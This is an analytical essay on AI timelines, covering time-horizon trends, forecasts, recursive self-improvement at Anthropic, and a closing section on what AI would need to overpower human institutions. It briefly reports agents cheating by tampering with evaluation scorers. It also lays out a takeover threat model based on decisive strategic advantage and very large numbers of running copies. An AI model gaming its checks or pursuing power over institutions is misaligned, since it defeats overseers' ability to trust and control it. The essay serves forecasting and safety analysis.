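Five of the six dates fall before 2031, and the sixth falls only months later. A projection that starts instead from the reported working week in September 2026 and uses a doubling time of 3.6 months gives May 2028. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, makes a similar projection and says that such dates show what follows if the trend continues and do not predict when AI will replace any product.

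Someone who doubts premise 1 must therefore expect the trend to slow sharply, or believe that AI could have a year-long horizon on these tasks and still fail at most expert work. Even the people who have relied most on the trend are unsure about the second possibility. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used time horizons to forecast an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called it unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

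### Evidence from other tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch AI's finding that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's rate and about every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. The index therefore supports the faster estimates of METR's trend, although it too consists largely of tasks with checkable answers.

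AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version that month and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the test saturated. In November, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz) reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. If the proof stands, AI can contribute to the best work in at least one expert field. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because its results are so easy to check.

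### Doubts about the measurements

METR warned in 2026 that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because it contained too few tasks that long. The November update adds longer tasks, but the data for the longest horizons are the least certain because the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. Timing several experts for weeks on each task would be slow and expensive.

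Such errors affect the estimated time horizons much more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the error would shift a forecast by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time.

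Cheating is harder to correct for. An agent can raise its score by tampering with the program that checks its work. After investigating the Hugging Face hack, METR reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Testers overstate the horizon if they count a cheat as a success, but they may understate it if they count the cheat as a failure, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. A constant rate of cheating would shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope, but a rate that rises with each new model would make progress look faster or slower than it is, depending on how testers count cheats.

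Reliability is another difficulty. A reader commenting on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that a 50% success rate is very useful when a person checks every result, but disastrous when the output goes straight to a customer. The reader thinks the second case requires a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. As a rough estimate from the curve, with *k* equal to 1, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would shrink to about 50 minutes at 95% and just under one minute at 99.9%.

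If horizons double every four months, the 95% horizon would still reach a working year around the end of 2029, and the 99.9% horizon would reach it in late 2031. If they double every seven months, the 99.9% horizon would not reach a working year until early 2036. These dates are only illustrations, because nobody has measured success that precisely on long tasks and the curve may have a different shape at its ends. A 99.9% success rate is also a higher standard than anyone sets for people, who often fail at year-long projects.

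### Tidy tasks and messy work

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most expert work. All of the original tasks could be scored automatically, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Real work is usually messier, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that in the original data no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart covers only programming and AI research and does not measure how many jobs AI could displace.

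METR has tried to test this with new tasks. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's own researchers, who found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. These results count against any claim that a model with a week-long horizon can do a week of an expert's job.

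The best evidence on messy work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By kind of work, it ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In January, Dalrymple expected AI to be able to automate a full day of research work in 2026, according to The Tribune's *What the UK-based researcher is warning about AI in about 5 years*, but on OpenAI's figures, agents still failed at most tasks of about that length in October.

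A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about a twentieth of the week-long horizon (in working hours) reported from METR's tests. Naam finds a larger gap at an 80% success rate. He calculates that agents reach that rate on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The horizons that others infer from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the well-known charts, and the forecasts based on them, badly misrepresent what AI can do.

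Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may work as much as ten times faster. A task that counts as ten hours on METR's scale might then count as one hour at OpenAI, where specialists do the work. Even if specialists were ten times faster, a threefold or fourfold gap would remain.

A constant gap would not cause a long delay, as Naam also recognises, since even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings. His stronger claim is that AI's performance on real work is improving more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much less between June and October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

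At lower success rates, OpenAI's figures look more like the benchmarks. Agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. So the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI warns that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The true improvement was larger if researchers began to hand over harder work, and smaller if they learned to choose tasks that suit agents.

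These figures allow a stricter extrapolation. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would have to double nearly 13 times to reach 2,000 hours. If it doubled every four months, it would get there in early 2031, and if it doubled every seven months, in spring 2034. It would take until after 2036 only if the doubling time were longer than about nine and a half months. Naam's evidence makes a doubling time that long plausible, but it covers only a few months at one company. The next year of such data will be better evidence on premise 1 than another benchmark record.

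### Limits to growth

Progress might also slow because developers run short of electricity, chips or money. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment that year, 77% more than in 2025. Four more years of growth at that rate would take annual spending above $7 trillion, which seems very unlikely. Electricity supply is also hard to expand quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre drew about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

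*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gives a further reason to expect slower growth. Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. The post forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing spending. Developers could multiply spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was small, but once it makes up much of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

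The slowdown has not clearly appeared yet. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data over the following 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Premise 1 could still hold even after a large slowdown. If the doubling time were four months until the start of 2028 and eight months afterwards, METR's 80% horizon would still reach a working year in 2030. The more pessimistic calculation, which starts from 16 minutes, would put that point in early 2034.

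Some researchers think the whole approach will fail. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, September 2026). He argues that AI needs to learn how the physical world works and plan with that knowledge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long held that language models are too unreliable in unfamiliar situations. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he warned that METR's graph could be intriguing without meaning very much. In September 2026, he denied that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

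LeCun and Marcus could be right about AGI even though AI has passed many tests, because the tests leave out much of what they think is missing. But their objection to premise 1 is weaker than it first seems. The premise covers AI of any design, and today's agents already combine language models with reinforcement learning, tools and long sequences of actions. It also concerns cognitive work, so a system that understood physical objects poorly might still do most of what lawyers, programmers and economists do. If language models stall, the date depends on how quickly researchers find something better, which can't be predicted by extrapolating trends.

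### Forecasts and what they forecast

*AI 2027* depicted a progression from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress through the end of 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, full automation of coding would come in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, which would move superintelligence to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, but they published the individual comparisons, and few forecasters make predictions specific enough to grade. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than 100 times, which would suggest a lower grade.

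The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

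In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that AI was already speeding up the company's progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this finding. Less than three months earlier, under even the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so much acceleration by November was less than 4%. A surprise that large is a good reason to change the forecast, but also a reason to doubt the precision of the new one.

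In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

Larger groups have given later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the median for a group of forecasters with strong records was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. A July 2026 copy of the question list on the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general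 AI system. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said in a September 2026 report that there is a "realistic possibility" that superintelligence will emerge within five years. NDTV presented this as a warning that people might lose control within five years, but the sentence it quotes gives that timeframe only for the emergence of superintelligence. British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" for a probability of about 40–50%, but the institute may not have meant anything so exact, and Mowshowitz uses the same words for something he considers unlikely.

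| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | One system passes a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
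| Metaculus (July 2026) | One system passes harder tests, including the assembly of a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (spring 2026) | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Alan Turing Institute (September 2026) | AI exceeds people at almost all important cognitive tasks | "Realistic possibility" within five years |

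Different definitions account for some of this spread. The two Metaculus forecasts are four years apart, and only the question with the later date requires a robot. AI Impacts also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which ought to follow soon after they can do every task. The combined answer was 2116, nearly 70 years after the answer about tasks. Such a large gap between the answers to two similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the date.

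The choice of definition matters more because AI's abilities are uneven. The former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner calls them "spiky" in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He considers AI already superintelligent in mathematics in many ways, though it still lacks common sense in places. If a definition requires success in *every* occupation, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does, the date depends on AI's weakest field. AI could do 95% of expert work years before it met that standard, and it might meet Carlsmith's lower standard, which covers only tasks that confer power, even sooner.

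Differences in definitions don't explain the largest disagreement, however. Lifland and colleagues' second milestone is at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, because it requires AI to beat the top experts, not just the 90th percentile. Yet they give it a substantial chance of arriving before 2028, more than 20 years ahead of the panel's median. Some of that gap may exist because the panel answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic. The rest is disagreement about whether skill at checkable tasks will soon carry over to everything else.

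The panel's record is a reason to discount its date somewhat. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The results from OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI are also a reason to discount the earliest dates, because they show that agents still fail at much ordinary work. Overall, the evidence makes it more likely than not that AI will do most expert cognitive work by the end of 2036. Whether it will do so by the end of 2031 is much less clear, because performance on real work would have to keep improving nearly as fast as benchmark scores have.

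## Whether AI doing AI research would speed progress up

Premise 2, that AI would improve quickly beyond human level, rests mainly on recursive self-improvement. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models judged how much Claude led, and people still supervised the work.

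The share of a company's code that AI writes is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up its progress. A company could have AI write all its code and progress no faster if coding was not the bottleneck.

### How the loop works

Researchers use a model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Some of this work yields better algorithms, so the next model can do more with the same computing power, and the developer can run more copies of it on the same chips. That model therefore contributes more research than the one before it, and the cycle repeats.

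Improvement is recursive when the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, this loop can run through a whole organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. A growing role for AI in research does not by itself show that improvement is recursive.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement to one that has fully automated it. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and the computing power used to train models, stop growing. In their models, machines that can design better machines might not set off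 Good's intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

The potential AI research workforce is large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort could grow 25-fold. AI effort could grow that fast because running a model of a given quality becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. If AI effort equalled human effort one year, the total would be about 13 times as large the next. These figures don't show how much progress the extra effort would produce.

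### A simple model

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips, and let *E* be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

*S* = *E*^*r*

where *r* measures the return to research. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that the rate at which new effort arrives is proportional to *S*.

To double *S*, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. By then the software is twice as good, so effort arrives twice as fast. Dividing the first factor by the second gives

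time for the next doubling / time for this one = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1, the extra effort and the extra speed cancel out, and every doubling takes the same amount of time. Progress slows down if *r* is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1. The last column shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a 1,000-fold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
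|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |

At *r* = 1.2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would mathematically fit into about four and a half years, though real software would reach some limit first.

To estimate *r*, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, and assume that research inputs also roughly triple. That puts *r* at about 1, the dividing line. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 2.5-fold a year, for the early stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold a year, for all methods together. With the same growth in inputs, those figures would make *r* about 0.8 and 2.1. The historical data therefore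 can't show whether *r* is above or below 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, read the evidence more favourably and think the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how far it might go. Besides *r*, their model includes the initial speed-up from automating AI research, how far present software is from its ultimate limits, and the diminishing returns from many researchers working in parallel.

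Forethought's summary of the paper gives about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. "Years" here means progress at recent rates from software and computing power combined, so extra chips would make the compression greater. The version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold software improvement might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking at 120 times human speed.

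Both probabilities assume that AI can already do all AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Combining his figure with theirs would give roughly a one-in-three chance that AI research is automated by then and the three-year compression follows, though Clark's definition was not exactly the same as theirs.

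Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The limits of software are especially uncertain. One of them accepted, in a comment on the LessWrong version, that the range they had used for those limits was much too narrow and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

### What METR found at Anthropic

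The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz quotes the report's list of what they could examine, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency
- staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents
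- internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement behind this conclusion is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

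METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but is very uncertain about that number. Taken literally, the estimate means Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and twice as fast as before with it. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

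If compute did not contribute to the acceleration, software must have sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which are typical industry estimates. Together they are equivalent to a 13.5-fold annual increase in compute. Doubling the pace would fit two years of that growth into one, a 182-fold increase (13.5 × 13.5). If compute still grew only 4.5-fold, software would have to improve about 40-fold a year instead of threefold, a jump large enough to warrant seeing the data.

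However, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and its redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. KSL reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That may well be true, but readers must still take the most important finding on trust. METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

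The published result has weaknesses too. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Thomas adds in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies by more than the confidence interval when METR changes its method of analysis.

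The case for acceleration also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, judging by the public models alone, progress could have jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. But METR may have underestimated the speed-up if AI is taking over more research tasks and accelerating progress further.

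Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, with good reason. In its own 2025 experiment, AI slowed experienced programmers down while they believed it was speeding them up.

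Most of the benefit so far comes from AI that assists human researchers. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Benjamin Todd has extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection depends on AI taking over the hardest and most important work as smoothly as it took over the easier work.

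### What Anthropic had said before

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. According to METR, the argument relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it. METR later said that Anthropic's public August risk report also understated the acceleration already under way.

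By autumn Anthropic's estimates had risen. The technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR says its estimate of 1.9 times is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer, unreleased models. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error, so METR and Anthropic disagree less about the numbers than about what to conclude from them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

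McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a company report "in the coming weeks" on the pace of progress and where Anthropic stands against that policy. A report explaining what caused the speed-up would be more useful than another estimate of its size.

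### Faster progress without a runaway

Progress can double in speed without the loop being able to sustain itself. Suppose every 10% of progress from outside inputs leads, through better AI research, to another 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on. The total is 20%, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but it does not keep accelerating. The loop's strength here is 0.5, because each gain leads to another half its size, and a runaway requires a strength of at least 1.

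Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the actual strength in September. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If *r* is 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

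They estimate the real gain at about 9% for each point on the index. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff said that Claude Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive. The 9% is that fourfold gain spread over the 16 points, with compounding. They therefore conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but appear to be getting stronger.

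The METR report is consistent with this. A gain of 9% where the threshold is 15% implies a loop strength of about 0.56, which would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast. METR found roughly a doubling. The match is partly luck, because the inputs are crude, but it shows that the same loop could produce everything METR observed without runaway progress. The two groups also overlap, since Tom Cunningham, the paper's lead author, works at METR.

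Still, the conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the estimated 9%. But the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and if the true gain was twofold, the estimate falls to about 4% per point. Reasonable inputs put the loop on either side of the threshold, so this calculation is equally weak evidence for reassurance and alarm.

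### Limited computing power

AIs doing AI research would still need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. If progress is limited by how many experiments can be run, extra researchers, human or AI, will mostly be waiting for chips.

Waiting for experiments could limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose that 55% of the time in a research project is work that AI can speed up, and 45% is waiting for experiments. Making that work 12 times as fast, as Anthropic's staff claim, would make the whole project only about twice as fast. Even AI that did the work instantly would make the project just 2.2 times as fast. If these proportions were realistic and the staff's estimates of their own productivity were right, Anthropic would already have most of the speed-up it could get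 this way.

They may not be realistic, because better researchers can also choose better experiments and learn more from each. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of research labour and experimental compute to try to measure how far labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive. Much depends on whether experiments have to grow as models grow. If a developer can learn what it needs from small models, chips are much less of a constraint.

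Eth and Davidson think there are possible workarounds for costly experiments and for the months it takes to train each new system from scratch. One obvious workaround is to experiment on small models, but this may miss many important improvements. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only about 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the best ideas apparently help only with a great deal of compute, so progress in algorithms might slow too if developers stopped adding compute.

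METR's findings weaken this objection for the next year or so. Anthropic made faster progress without faster growth in training compute, and METR tentatively found that neither compute for experiments nor compute for training would be a major obstacle over the next 12 months.

But Anthropic's computing power was still growing. Worldwide AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. No company has yet tried to make fast progress on a fixed number of chips, the situation in the simple model. So Whitfill and Wu's question remains open, and it matters more if physical production limits the supply of chips.

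More capable AI may also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, creating a second feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software.

### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on implausible assumptions about growth. He says that good ideas become harder to find, and that exponential increases in computing power have often brought much slower improvements in what computers can do. In his view, anyone who expects AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate for a long time needs strong evidence that AI is different, and he does not think the idea's philosophical defenders have supplied any.

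There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it does not rule out a runaway. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet chip density grew by about 35% a year over roughly four decades, while research effort grew by only about 7% a year. On the simple model, *r* would be about 5, far above the threshold. If better chips had increased the supply of chip designers in proportion, progress would have accelerated dramatically even though each doubling took more work. Whether AI research could accelerate in this way depends on how quickly its returns diminish, and its history is too short to show that.

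A stronger version of the objection is that the possible gains are limited. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, and so to produce temporary growth spurts. If two processes each use half the compute in a training run and AI can improve only one of them, total compute can fall by at most half. Likewise, software that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency. AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing models cheaper to run, and less in designing new kinds of model.

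METR found no sign of strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, which is evidence against the view that AI's contribution would run out quickly. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But a temporary spurt could look the same as the start of runaway progress for a year, so this evidence does little to weaken Thorstad's doubts about the long run.

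### Whether the gains reach real research

The loop works only if AI gets better at doing research, and most of the evidence for faster progress comes from benchmarks. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data found that agents were improving more slowly on real research tasks than in the well-known charts. That finding matters more here than it did for premise 1, because if benchmark scores rise faster than usefulness in research, each turn of the loop will speed up progress less than one would expect from the scores.

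METR's assessment is weak evidence against Naam's argument, since its headline figure comes from an index of checkable tasks and it covers a different company. But it does weaken one inference from his data, because Naam looks at how often agents finish tasks without help, whereas Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from AI working alongside people. An agent that fails half of its long tasks can still save a researcher weeks if the researcher can easily spot the failures.

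Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. AI might improve quickly at programming, mathematics and tuning algorithms, but only gradually at work whose results are hard to judge. A system that discovered how to learn efficiently from little data could turn narrow progress into broad progress, but nobody knows whether narrow progress leads to such a discovery. Given METR's evidence, Anthropic's acceleration could still be entirely narrow.

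Premise 2 could still hold without a runaway. If a leading developer kept up Anthropic's October 2026 pace until the end of 2031, it would make about as much progress as ten years at the earlier rate would have brought. At that earlier rate, AI went from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4.1 in about a year and a half. Ten years of such progress would probably take AI well past the best people at tasks with checkable answers, where it already rivals them. It would do the same in most other expert work only if gains on those tasks carried over. Whether they would is a bigger uncertainty for premise 2 than the exact value of *r*.

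## What AI would need to overpower human institutions

Even if AI improved as fast as premise 2 describes, it would at first be software on computers that people own. To gain control, it would have to turn its abilities into power over governments, armies and companies that did not want to give way. It would need what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and resources large enough to overcome all opposition.

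History offers few clear examples. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, yet the Soviet Union built its own. The Americans may have had a decisive advantage and chosen not to use it, or their stock of bombs may have been too small to subdue a country of that size.

Superior intelligence is not obviously necessary or sufficient for overpowering human institutions. Officers who seize power in a coup are seldom much cleverer than the ministers they arrest, but they have soldiers. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks will lose to a decent club player, because skill can make up for only so much missing material. AI would start with very few of the resources that matter in politics and war, so it matters how large its other advantages are.

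### Numbers and speed

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argued that AI would not have to be cleverer than people if there were enough of it. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run a great many copies:

copies running for a year = operations used in training / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

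Karnofsky relied on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. In round figures on that scale, training would take 10^30 operations, and running each copy would take 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the amount of computation used for training could instead run roughly 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training had taken three months, the same computers could run four times as many copies at once.

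Both inputs now look high for a system that arrives soon. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the largest run will reach about 10^28 operations in early 2027 and 10^30 only around 2030. Running a copy may also take less computation. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each fragment of text needs about 10^13 operations a second to write 50 fragments a second, which is about ten times as fast as a person speaks.

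| | Scale of the 2022 calculation | Rough scale for early 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for training | 10^30 | 10^28 |
| Operations per second for one copy | 10^14 | 10^13 |
| Copies running for a year | about 300 million | about 30 million |

Even thirty million is probably too many. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training a model, and agents often reason at length or attempt a hard task several times. Greenblatt's starting point of 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed equals the work of about 900,000 people. Karnofsky's total may therefore be several hundred times too large for the next few years, but his argument still holds, because even a million expert workers would far outnumber the research staff of the leading AI companies.

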